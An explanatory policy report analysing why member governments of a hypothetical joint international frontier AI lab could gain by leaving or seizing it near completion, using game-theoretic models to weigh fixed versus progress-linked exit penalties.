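# Rising incentives to leave a joint AI project as it nears transformative capability

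## What a joint AI lab is and why a late exit could pay

A joint AI lab is a single project that several governments own and oversee to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of its time. Its member states would fund and staff the lab together and share control of what it built. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a similar idea in its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). In the note, several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee an "international AGI project" that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

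Members of such a lab could have more reason to leave as the project nears completion. A member that leaves in the first year takes little with it and still has nearly all the work to do, but one that leaves near the end might take almost everything it needs to finish alone, and the reward for finishing first could be enormous. The founders can include a penalty for leaving in their agreement, but they have to set it years before anyone knows what leaving will be worth.

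### The nearest thing to one so far

No joint AI lab was operating in December 2026. The closest candidate is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December with the European Commission. According to the French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that operations will start in the second quarter of 2027.

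EFAI could grow into a joint AI lab, but as planned it would give a member very little to take with it if it left. A Polish newspaper report, Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, gives the fullest account of the plans. Two companies, AMD and Schwarz Digits, have promised more than €800 million over five years, some of it as computing power and engineering help. The seven states are considering adding up to 100 million GPU hours a year (GPUs are the chips that train AI models), equivalent to roughly 11,400 chips running day and night. The lab is to be a non-profit that practises open science and works on models of the physical world, new methods of machine learning and AI for scientific discovery. The body that will run it does not exist yet. If the lab publishes its results, a member gains no special advantage by leaving, since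 outsiders can read them too.

A joint AI lab that includes the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, remains hypothetical. The United States has so far preferred looser arrangements. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is Washington's current name for AI), the text covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Its framework does not cover building AI together. US contacts with China are even more limited. The two governments had discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November. After the summit in Shenzhen, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported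 that President Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Why governments might want one

Cost is the most obvious reason to share a project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, Belfield (2025) extrapolated the growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Belfield thought a training run 10,000 times larger was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of 2024-generation chips, five gigawatts of electricity and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. EFAI's 11,400 chips would be about a thousandth of the number needed, or less. Belfield assumes that more computing power will keep producing better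 models, and accepts that the case for a shared project becomes much weaker if it does not.

Smaller powers also worry about dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that a group of them could keep some meaningful freedom of action. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Paris that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

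Forethought argues that a multinational project would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely than a purely American one would, because it would constrain each participating government. Countries left out of a purely American project would have little say over AGI and, at worst, would risk "total disempowerment". The leading state also has reasons to share, because partners bring money and skilled people, and some control machines and materials needed to make advanced chips. The drawbacks Forethought lists are slower decisions, more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets.

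Fear of being excluded gives a state a reason to join the project at the start and, as the work nears completion, to worry that a partner will finish without it.

### Decisive capability and what a leaver keeps

Decisive capability is AI strong enough that whoever holds it first can gain a lasting economic or military lead over the rest. A weaker system gives its first holder a better product or weapon until rivals catch up, but a system that can do AI research could keep widening its holder's lead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that if AI sped up its own progress enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Researchers disagree about how large the first holder's advantage would be.

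Decisive capability depends on how far its holder is ahead of everyone else, whereas AGI is a level of ability that two rivals could reach within a week of each other without either gaining a lasting lead. According to Sada El-Balad's *كندا*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned in late 2026 that the world might be approaching the point where advanced systems improve themselves with little or no human guidance.

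A late exit means leaving the lab, or seizing it as host state, shortly before it reaches decisive capability. Four assets could stay in the hands of a member that did so:

- Trained staff. Scientists whom a government has sent to the lab can come home, and their government can offer them a national project to work on.
- Know-how. This includes the training methods, the engineering tricks and the long list of things that the lab tried and found useless. No agreement can make people forget it.
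- Copied model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training. They fit in a file, and whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again.
- Computing hardware on the member's own soil. The other members may own a share of a data centre, but they cannot carry it off.

The weights matter most late in the project, because by then they contain most of the work. They are also hard to guard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without a government's help. In a joint AI lab, one of the governments helping to protect the weights could also be the one that steals them. It would already have staff inside the lab and perhaps a legal right to inspect the systems.

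### Open withdrawal and seizure by the host

A member can leave openly by giving notice, ending its payments, recalling its staff, and starting or enlarging a programme at home. The remaining members keep the lab and can try to finish before the leaver does. Because they know it has left, they can also shut it out of whatever the lab still controls.

A host state can also leave the agreement but keep the lab by pushing its partners out. It could send officials into the data centres on its territory, take over the weights and unfinished training runs, and tell its partners that the project is now a national one. Forethought considers this case with the United States as host, and its design therefore includes kill switches that every founding member could use.

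The legal means may already exist. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the American Defense Production Act, which lets the government make private companies accept contracts needed for national defence and lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Read literally, the Act seems to allow the government to take over the computing resources for frontier AI. Whether this would work in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse is discussing a national project built from American companies. Equipment partly owned by foreign governments would raise further legal questions, but a government that believed it was months away from decisive capability might act before they were settled.

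Seizure is more dangerous to the other members than open withdrawal, which leaves them with a working lab. After a seizure, they may have only a claim for damages. In either case, the departing member can spend months secretly copying the lab's work while still attending every meeting.

### Leaving value, staying value and the exit penalty

Without an exit penalty, a member gains by leaving late if its leaving value exceeds its staying value. The leaving value is what the member expects to get if it leaves now, before any penalty. It accounts for the ordinary losses from going alone, such as losing chips in other countries. The staying value is what the member expects to get if it remains, given what it expects the others to do. An exit penalty is a loss that the agreement imposes on a member for leaving, such as a forfeited deposit or a ban on buying advanced chips from the other members.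 If the members can be sure of imposing it, the penalty deters exit when it is larger than the leaving value minus the staying value.

An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison can change. Suppose four equal members run a lab, sole possession of decisive capability is worth 100 to a state, and a shared success is worth 25 to each member. A member that leaves and fails to finish first gets nothing.

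| | Early in the project | Late in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a leaver finishes first | 5% | 50% |
| Cost of finishing alone | 20 | 4 |
| Leaving value | 5 − 20 = −15 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Chance that the lab succeeds if all stay | 60% | 90% |
| A member's share of the lab's remaining cost | 5 | 1 |
| Staying value | 15 − 5 = 10 | 22.5 − 1 = 21.5 |
| Leaving value minus staying value | −25 | 24.5 |

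Early in the project, leaving is a bad idea even without a penalty. Late in the project, a penalty of 20 would be too small to deter leaving, while a penalty of 25 would be just enough. The value of staying more than doubles as success gets closer, but the value of leaving rises much faster.

This result is not inevitable. If the late leaver had only a 25% chance of finishing first, its leaving value would be 21, slightly below the staying value, and it would stay without any threat of a penalty. Mistrust makes leaving more attractive. If each member came to suspect that the host was about to seize the lab, and so halved its estimate of a shared success from 90% to 45%, the staying value would drop to 10.25. The penalty would then have to exceed 35.75 to keep the member in, even though the technology had not changed.

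### Reasoning from the last round

Members' expectations about how the others will act late in the project also affect what they do early on. Game theorists analyze this by backward induction. They find the best move at the last stage, then the best move at each earlier stage given what will follow.

Two players play a game that they both know will last exactly ten rounds. In each round, each player chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0.

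No rounds follow round ten, so cooperating there can't encourage later cooperation. If the other player cooperates, cheating earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player cheats, cheating earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Cheating is better either way, so both cheat. Both players can foresee this in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The players finish with 10 points each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating throughout. This is called unravelling, in which cooperation collapses at the early stages because everyone foresees its collapse at a later one.

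The argument depends on the strong assumptions that both players know which round is the last, care only about points, and are confident that the other reasons in the same way. Members of a joint AI lab would know that a last stage was coming but not when, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that AI capabilities may improve in jumps with little notice. The stakes are also the same in every round of the game, whereas in the lab they would be by far the largest at the end of the project. And a state that has left a treaty cannot simply cooperate again in the next round.

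An exit penalty is meant to make staying the better choice in the last round, so that members don't expect an exit there and reason backwards to leaving earlier. Can a fixed penalty, set at the start, still outweigh the gain from leaving when that gain is largest? Or should the members agree on a penalty that rises with the lab's measured progress? Nobody has yet run a joint AI lab, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of deductive argument, published models of AI races, laboratory experiments, the history of nuclear partnerships, a commercial contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and draft treaties.

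## Whether a penalty fixed in advance can hold: the argument from the last stage

A fixed penalty F can deter a late exit if the founders set it at least as high as the largest gap, across all stages of the project, between a member's value from leaving and its value from staying. A member that expects its partners to stay then never gains by leaving. The gap may be small or negative for years, making F larger than necessary during that time, but a member pays it only if it leaves.

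The founders can therefore write a single figure for the penalty into the agreement if the prize, sole possession of decisive capability, meets three conditions. The prize must be bounded, or the gap may have no largest value. The founders must know the prize's size in advance, or at least a ceiling for it. The prize must also be comparable with the penalty, so that a large enough penalty can offset the gain from winning it.

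### When the founders cannot size the prize

Suppose that a member leaving at the very end has a 90% chance of winning the prize, and that staying is worth 45% of the prize. The gap between leaving and staying is then 45% of the prize, so the penalty F has to be at least 45 for a prize of 100 and at least 450 for a prize of 1,000. Because the gap grows with the prize, no finite penalty is enough if the prize has no ceiling. But if a member has only a 35% chance of winning alone, a larger prize favours staying, because the member's stake in the lab grows faster than its expected winnings outside.

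Governments may never regard the prize as infinite, but the penalty is limited in practice because partners can only take away what a state owns, trades or has deposited. Once a state expects to gain more than that by leaving rather than staying, a fixed penalty cannot deter it.

Even a bounded prize can be larger than the founders expect. If they expect a prize of 100 and set F at 50, the penalty holds for prizes up to about 111. If the prize turned out to be 150, the gap at the end would be 67.5 and the penalty would fail. To be safe, the founders would have to plan for the largest prize they thought possible instead of the average one, and terms that harsh might deter states from joining. They would also have little evidence for estimating the prize. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two AI powers to pause frontier development. In the worked example,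 survival has a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4, but Gan does not calibrate either number because there is no evidence to base them on.

In Gan's model, deterrence can also lapse while the prize stays the same. Each country pays for monitoring to catch the other advancing in secret. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep adding chips, so by month 24 the trailing country could catch up in less than six months, and deterring it takes about twice as much monitoring, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed. Similarly, founders of a joint AI lab could value the prize correctly but underestimate how quickly a leaver's chances would improve.

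The condition that the penalty and the prize be comparable is the hardest to check. Penalties are likely to be losses of money, trade or access to chips, while the prize is largely security and political control. A government that expects its rival to dominate it if it comes second may not give up the chance to come first for any sum. Winning might also let a state ignore the penalty, however large the agreement makes it.

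Exit terms could avoid the problem of comparison by reducing a leaver's chance of winning. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require a withdrawing state to help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI afterwards. If terms like these cut a late leaver's chance of winning from 90% to 45%, leaving would be worth no more than staying, however large the prize. Such terms would be harder to apply in a joint AI lab, because the lab would have spent years training its members' scientists to build the technology that the terms are meant to deny a leaver.

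### A six-stage example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two equal members run a lab through six stages. A member that leaves races its partner for a prize worth 100. Its chance of winning rises from 10% if it leaves at stage 1 to 90% if it leaves at stage 6, and otherwise the partner wins. Staying together to the end is worth 45 to each member. Only the first member to leave incurs a penalty, which is 30 and benefits nobody.

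| Stage | Leaver's chance of winning | Gain from leaving, before any penalty | Value of leaving after a penalty of 30 | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −35 | −20 | 35 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.20 | −25 | −10 | 35 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.35 | −10 | 5 | 35 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5 | 20 | 35 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.70 | 25 | 40 | 35 | Leave |
| 6 | 0.90 | 45 | 60 | 45 | Leave |

The third column compares leaving with staying together to the end. The fifth gives what a member can expect from waiting, once it has worked out what will happen next. This column is filled in from the bottom up.

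At stage 6, leaving brings 90 − 30 = 60, which is more than the 45 from staying. Both members know this, so both try to leave first, and each is equally likely to succeed. The first to leave gets 60, and the other keeps a 10% chance of the prize, worth 10. Each member's expected payoff from reaching stage 6 is therefore (60 + 10) / 2 = 35.

At stage 5, leaving brings 70 − 30 = 40, while waiting brings only 35 because it leads to the rush at stage 6. So the lab breaks up at stage 5, even though the penalty of 30 exceeds the gain of 25 from leaving there. The penalty would have been large enough if the members had trusted each other to stay at stage 6.

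At stage 4, leaving brings a member 50 − 30 = 20. If both members wait and then rush to leave at stage 5, the first gets 40 and the other gets 30, an average of 35. Both prefer to wait, so the unravelling stops at stage 4 and neither leaves in the first four stages.

A penalty between 40 and 45 would only delay the break-up to stage 6. Any penalty above 45 lets the lab survive all six stages, as long as each member expects the other to stay. But with F at 50, a member that expected its partner to leave at stage 6 would rather leave first and get 40 than stay behind and get 10. This fear could break up a lab that neither member had any other reason to leave. To prevent that, a penalty that benefits nobody would have to be above 80.

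The founders could do much better by paying the forfeited sum to the partner left behind. With a penalty of 50, a member deserted at stage 6 would then have 10 + 50 = 60, while the leaver would have 40, so fear of being deserted would no longer be a reason to leave. Even the inadequate penalty of 30 would keep the lab together for one more stage, because the rush at stage 6 would be worth 50 on average, while leaving at stage 5 would still bring 40.

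### Why the centipede game unravels to the first move

In the centipede game, nothing stops the unravelling. Rosenthal (1981) described the game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, and later writers gave it its name. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass, and the total at stake grows with every pass. The six-move version below follows the payoffs in Aumann (1998), *On the Centipede Game*.

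| If the game stops at | Who stops it | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| Move 2 | Bob | 1 | 4 |
| Move 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| Move 4 | Bob | 3 | 6 |
| Move 5 | Ann | 6 | 5 |
| Move 6 | Bob | 5 | 8 |
| The end | Nobody | 8 | 7 |

At move 6, Bob stops because stopping gives him 8 and passing gives him 7. Ann foresees this at move 5 and stops with 6, since passing would leave her with 5. Bob foresees that at move 4, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so Ann stops at move 1 and collects 2. If both had kept passing, Ann would have received 8 and Bob 7.

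A common objection is that this reasoning depends on how rational players would behave at moves they never reach. Aumann found a proof that avoids this problem. It assumes only that the players choose rationally whenever they actually have to choose, and that both know this, both know that the other knows it, and so on. If play could go beyond the first move, there would be a last move that it could reach. The player moving just before that would know that the other was about to stop, and could gain a point by stopping first. Play would therefore never reach the later move, which contradicts the assumption that it could, so play must end at the first move.

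The two games differ in how much a player loses by being second. In the centipede game, a player who passes and then sees the other stop ends up one point worse off than if he had stopped himself. This is true at every move, so the fear of being second carries back to the first move. In the six-stage lab, a member that leaves early incurs the penalty for a poor chance of winning. Leaving at stage 4 brings 20, while even the member left behind at stage 5 gets 30, so a member would wait for stage 5 even if it were certain to lose the rush there.

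Real members might be worse off than that. Suppose a host state that left at stage 5 or 6 could seize the data centres, reducing its partner's payoff by a further 40. If either member might be the one to do this, the rush at stage 5 would be worth only 15 on average. Leaving at stage 4 would bring 20, so the lab would break up a stage earlier. The more a late leaver can hurt those it leaves, the more a joint AI lab resembles the centipede game. Strong national AI programmes would have a similar effect by making it worthwhile to leave earlier.

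Rosenthal did not think that sensible players would stop at the first move, and in later experiments few people did. He proposed that players should treat each other's choices as uncertain, and gave an example in which a player picks the better of two options with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in value, up to a maximum of 1. In his version of the game, the last player gains 1 by stopping, so passes with a probability of 10%. The player before that expects 7.3 from passing and 8 from stopping, so passes with a probability of 22%. The chance of passing keeps rising with each step back towards the start of the game, and reaches 100% before the first move is reached.

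Rosenthal's argument is less reassuring for a joint AI lab because the last player in his example has so little to gain by stopping. Under the same rule, a gain of 1.25 would make stopping certain. The more a partner stood to gain by leaving a lab, the less reason the other members would have to doubt that it would leave.

### If nobody knows which stage is the last

Backward induction has to start from a last stage, and *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, notes that the argument fails without one. The ten-round game from the previous section can be changed so that it has no fixed limit, only some chance after each round that another will follow. Both players cooperate until one cheats, and then both cheat in every later round. The first player to cheat gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in each round that follows (1 instead of 3). If the chance of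 another round is at least one half, the players can expect at least one more round on average, so the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the gain.

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that an "exponentially small departure" from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a discussion paper on the same problem, explains that the departure can be so small that the players always know the number of rounds to within one and almost always know it exactly.

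Nobody could say in advance which training run would produce decisive capability, but this uncertainty may help a joint AI lab less than it seems, because the members would be watching the same test results. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024) studies partners who each know when they must leave but not when the other must. Suppose that working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If the two exit dates are independent and the partnership has at least a one-in-three chance of surviving each period, both can keep working until the final period. A partner who is about to leave thinks the other probably expects to stay longer, and works today so that the other will work tomorrow.

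If both partners knew both dates, cooperation would collapse. It also becomes harder to sustain when the dates are likely to coincide. In the same example, the strategy of working until one's last period unless the other has shirked fails once there is a 50% chance that both have the same date. Salmi constructs a more complicated strategy, in which the partners start to choose at random whether to work as their exit dates approach, that can support cooperation for most of a long partnership unless the dates are certain to coincide. Governments reading the same progress reports would be closer to the harder case, in which the dates are likely to coincide.

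Uncertainty about which stage is last would solve only part of the problem in the six-stage example. At stage 5, a member leaves because it foresees the rush to leave at stage 6. If it thought there was less than an even chance of a rush before the lab finished its work, waiting would be worth more than 40 and it would stay. But at stage 6, leaving brings 60 and staying to the end brings 45, whether the end is one month away or ten. A member doesn't need to know which stage is last to act on that difference, so the penalty still has to cover the largest gap between the payoffs from leaving and staying.

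Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race with no last stage. Two firms can each speed up or pause whenever they like, and both risk a disaster if the more advanced firm goes beyond what is safe. The threat of racing later can support restraint now. But when the risk of disaster is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, the only outcome is that they race forever.

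Founders could hide the lab's progress from the members so that nobody could tell how near the end was, but this secrecy might also make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find this effect when firms can keep new capabilities hidden for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Members of a joint AI lab would face this danger if secrecy about the shared work also made it easier for one of them to copy that work or run its own project.

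### Doubt about the other member

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that cooperation can also survive a known last round if one player is slightly unsure what sort of player the other is. In the paper's model, each player gets 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats alone gets more than 1, and the victim gets less than 0. One player believes there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

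A rational player has good reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If he cheats while his opponent is cooperating, she learns that he is rational. The usual backward reasoning then applies, and both cheat in every remaining round. While many rounds are left, he loses more from this than he gains by cheating once. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player cheats has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the strength of the doubt but not on the length of the game.

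With a doubt of 10%, a payoff of 1.5 for the lone cheat and −1 for the victim, the formula in Kreps and colleagues' paper guarantees that the rational player will imitate tit-for-tat while more than 72 rounds remain. That covers more than nine-tenths of a 1,000-round game, but none of a project with six stages, or even thirty. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose, so cooperation could last longer. Still, the guarantee doesn't cover the last rounds, which have the most at stake for a joint AI lab.

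They also consider a milder doubt, in which each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation can then last until near the end, but only if both players have this doubt, and even then they may fail to cooperate. Governments might find this version more realistic, since one member could suspect that another would honour the agreement whatever happened, perhaps because its courts or voters would insist.

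A suspicion like that would delay the break-up in the six-stage example but not prevent it. Suppose a member at stage 5 thinks its partner may be loyal to the end. If the partner is loyal, the member can wait, leave unopposed at stage 6 and collect 60. If not, it faces the usual rush, worth 35. Waiting is better than taking the 40 it could get now if the chance of loyalty is above 20%. The lab then survives stage 5, but the member leaves at stage 6, when it has a 90% chance of winning.

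Members would also find it hard to learn whom to trust. At the first three stages, a member would lose by leaving even without a penalty, so loyal and disloyal members would both stay. Years of good behaviour early in the project would therefore reveal very little about what a partner would do at the end.

Doubt can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which fears that its rival may be of a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is complete and each firm immediately sees what the other does, backward induction helps them stop in time, because each knows that if it stops at a certain level of technology, its rival will stop too. Governments that have spent decades preparing for conflict with each other seem more likely to suspect that a partner is secretly racing than that it would stay loyal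 against its own interest.

### Relations that continue after the prize is won

A state that leaves an agreement usually still has to deal with the other members, so the game continues after the lab's last stage. It trades with them, borrows from them and may depend on them for defence. If a late exit would ruin those relations, the loss works like an addition to F, even without a clause in the agreement.

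A winner with a lasting lead may have less need of its former partners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the second mover can get a share of the market, though that share is expected to be close to zero. A state in that position would have little to offer the winner or threaten it with.

In the six-stage example, suppose there is no formal penalty and a leaver loses its good relations only when it fails to win. At stage 4 it fails half the time, so relations worth 10 are enough to cancel the gain of 5 from leaving. At stage 5 they would have to be worth about 83. At stage 6 the leaver fails only one time in ten, so they would have to be worth 450, more than four times the prize.

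A long future can even make leaving more attractive. Gan cites Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), who showed that two sides may choose conflict even without any misunderstanding, because an advantage won today keeps bringing benefits later. The more a government cares about the next fifty years, the more it may want a permanent lead from the start.

Continuing relations would restrain a leaver far better if the first holder's advantage lasted only a few months, or if the winner still needed chip-making machines that only its partners could supply. They would also restrain some members more than others. A small state that relied on the others for its defence would risk a great deal by leaving, even if it expected to finish first. A large state with its own army, chip factories and data centres would risk much less, and would also be the most able to finish alone.

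## Whether the penalty should rise with the lab's progress

A rising penalty deters a late exit no better than a fixed penalty equal to its maximum. In the six-stage example, a penalty of 50 covers the largest gain from leaving, whether it applies from the first day or is reached by rising from zero as the gains grow. In the early stages, the fixed penalty exceeds the gain from leaving by a wider margin than the rising one does.

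That spare margin can matter if, for example, mistrust halves the value of staying from 45 to 22.5. Under the fixed penalty, a member that left at stage 3 would get 35 − 50 = −15, and it would have no reason to leave before stage 6. Under a rising penalty that was still zero at stage 3, it would get 35 and leave then.

The better arguments for a rising penalty concern the terms on which states join. Governments leave joint projects for reasons unrelated to winning a race, such as an election or a budget crisis. Under a fixed penalty, a member that left at stage 1 of the example would face the full 50 even though its departure would do its partner no harm, since the partner would then have a 90% chance of the prize.

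Before signing, governments would weigh the risk of having to pay the penalty. A government that saw a one-in-five chance of having to leave during the first three stages would count a fixed penalty of 50 as an expected cost of 10, more than a fifth of the 45 that the lab offers it. A penalty that stayed at zero through those stages would cost it nothing. This objection to a fixed penalty is weaker if the forfeited sum goes to the partner, because two members that are equally likely to leave can then expect to receive as much as they pay. The objection still applies to a state with unstable politics, which a harsh fixed penalty would deter sooner than a state that never expected to pay.

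A rising penalty can also correct for a wrong guess about the prize. A fixed penalty of 50 failed when the prize turned out to be 150 instead of 100. A rule that set the final penalty at half the latest estimate of the prize would have raised it to 75, which is enough. The members would need to agree on this rule at the start, because a member already thinking of leaving would veto any later increase. They would also need a measure that tracks the prize, or at least how much a leaver could gain.

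### Progress certified a stage late

In the example, a penalty schedule of 0, 0, 0, 10, 30 and 50 is enough to deter leaving, because leaving never brings more than 40, while staying brings 45. As with the fixed penalty of 50, paying the forfeited sum to the partner removes the fear of being deserted.

The schedule works only if the members know which stage they have reached. Testing takes time, and so does getting several governments to accept the results. If certification runs one stage behind the work, the penalties in force will be those for the previous stage.

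| Stage | Gain from leaving, before any penalty | Penalty if certified on time | What a leaver gets | Penalty if certified one stage late | What a leaver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −35 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −25 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −10 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 6 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

With the delay, leaving is worth more than staying at stages 4, 5 and 6. If the forfeited sum benefits nobody, the lab breaks up at stage 4, where leaving is worth 50 and waiting for the rush at stage 5 is worth only 45 on average. The fixed penalty of 30 was too small, but it kept the same lab together until stage 5. A penalty that rises late can therefore do worse than a fixed penalty that is too small, even if the rising one peaks much higher.

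The founders could allow for the delay by scheduling each increase earlier. A schedule of 0, 0, 10, 30, 50 and 50, applied one stage late, puts the right penalties in force from stage 4 onwards. For a two-stage delay, the schedule would need to be 0, 10, 30, 50, 50 and 50, and for a three-stage delay it would start at 10 and peak by stage 3. The slower the certification, the more a rising penalty resembles a fixed one and the harsher it is on early leavers.

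The delay in stages is what matters, and it can grow even if the delay in weeks does not. A report made every three months is never more than a quarter of a stage out of date when a stage takes a year, but it can be two stages out of date if the late stages take six weeks each. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI-driven research could bring a surge of advances in training "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A reporting timetable that suited the project's founding years might be far too slow by then.

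One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that the penalty rises on fixed dates unless the certifiers find that the lab has progressed more slowly than planned. A member that wanted a low penalty would then have to prove slow progress, and could gain nothing by delaying the tests.

### Penalties that a strong leaver can ignore

In the example so far, the partners can always collect the penalty. But enforceability, the chance that they can still impose it after the exit, may fall as the lab advances. The figures below, again invented, start at 1, meaning certainty, and fall to 0.3 at the last stage.

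| Stage | Gain from leaving, before any penalty | Enforceability | Penalty in the agreement | Expected penalty | Penalty needed in the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | about 6 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | about 42 |
| 6 | 45 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 150 |

The expected penalty is the agreed sum multiplied by its enforceability. It peaks at stage 5 and then falls, although the agreed sum keeps rising. To outweigh a gain of 45 when the partners have only a 30% chance of collecting, the agreement would have to set a penalty of 45 / 0.3 = 150, which is more than the whole prize. A state might be unable to pay that much, and it would have more reason to resist paying, which could reduce enforceability further.

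Even a 30% chance of collecting the penalty may be optimistic. A member that leaves at stage 6 fails to win the prize only 10% of the time, so even if the partners collected from every member that failed, they would also have to collect from about two in nine winners to reach 30%.

A fixed penalty has the same problem at the end, because it too would have to be 150. It also creates a worse problem at the start, when the partners could collect the full 150 from a member that left at stage 1. Falling enforceability therefore strengthens the case for a rising penalty over a fixed one, but it also makes both less likely to work.

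The political scientist Robert Powell has explained why a promise to pay later may lose its value when power shifts. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) identified a common mechanism in studies of subjects such as revolutions, civil wars and high public debt, and in *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced several causes of war to it. Fighting destroys wealth, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer. But no higher authority can hold states to that division, and a state that will be stronger tomorrow may have good reason to break the promises it makes today.

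A small example shows how a shift in power can lead to war. Two states divide 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. The stronger state could fight now and secure 60, leaving 20 for its rival and destroying the other 20. A peaceful split of 70 to 30 would be better for both. But from next year the rival will be able to secure 70 of the remaining 90, whatever it has promised. The stronger state can count on at most 30 from peace, 10 this year and 20 afterwards, so it fights now. If the rival could secure only 35 of the 90, the stronger state could receive up to 65 in peace and would not need to fight. The outcome depends on the size and speed of the shift in power.

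In a joint AI lab, the member that leaves late corresponds to the state that expects to be stronger tomorrow, and the penalty it owes corresponds to the promised payment. At stage 2 the leaver would still need its partners' trade and probably their chips, so they could make it pay. The penalty could be harder to enforce at stage 6, when the leaver might be months from a capability that would let it defy its partners. They might also be less willing to punish a state that could soon dominate them, and might seek good terms with it instead.

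Powell's argument also suggests that if the partners expect a penalty to become worthless at stage 6, they have a reason to act at stage 4 or 5, perhaps by cutting off a suspected leaver or seizing the lab's hardware first. They could instead spend money to keep the penalty enforceable, for example by maintaining a rival project that could catch up with a leaver. Powell notes that states may choose to fight when permanent deterrence would cost more than trying to remove the threat. The joint lab could become too expensive to keep if its members had to prepare constantly for each other's departure.

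These arguments come from models of war, where the choices are starker than in a research partnership. Members of a lab can punish each other without using force, and a member that leaves gains an advantage only if its own project succeeds. But promises about the future pose the same difficulty in both cases. Powell explains in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that states can commit to dividing what exists today but not what will exist later.

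A loss that a member suffers before or at exit does not depend on its later willingness to pay. Its partners might already hold a deposit, or be able to switch off computing power it relies on. In the example, each point lost for certain at exit at stage 6 deters as much as 3.3 points owed afterwards. The partners could replace the debt of 150 with a certain loss of 45, or combine a certain loss of 30 with a debt of 50.

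Making such a loss rise over time is difficult because members may have to pay in more as the lab advances, and a member that plans to leave will refuse the next payment. If that payment is due at stage 3 or 4, the partners get a warning while leaving is still worth little. If it is due at stage 6, the member leaves at the same moment it refuses, so the refusal gives the partners no advance warning.

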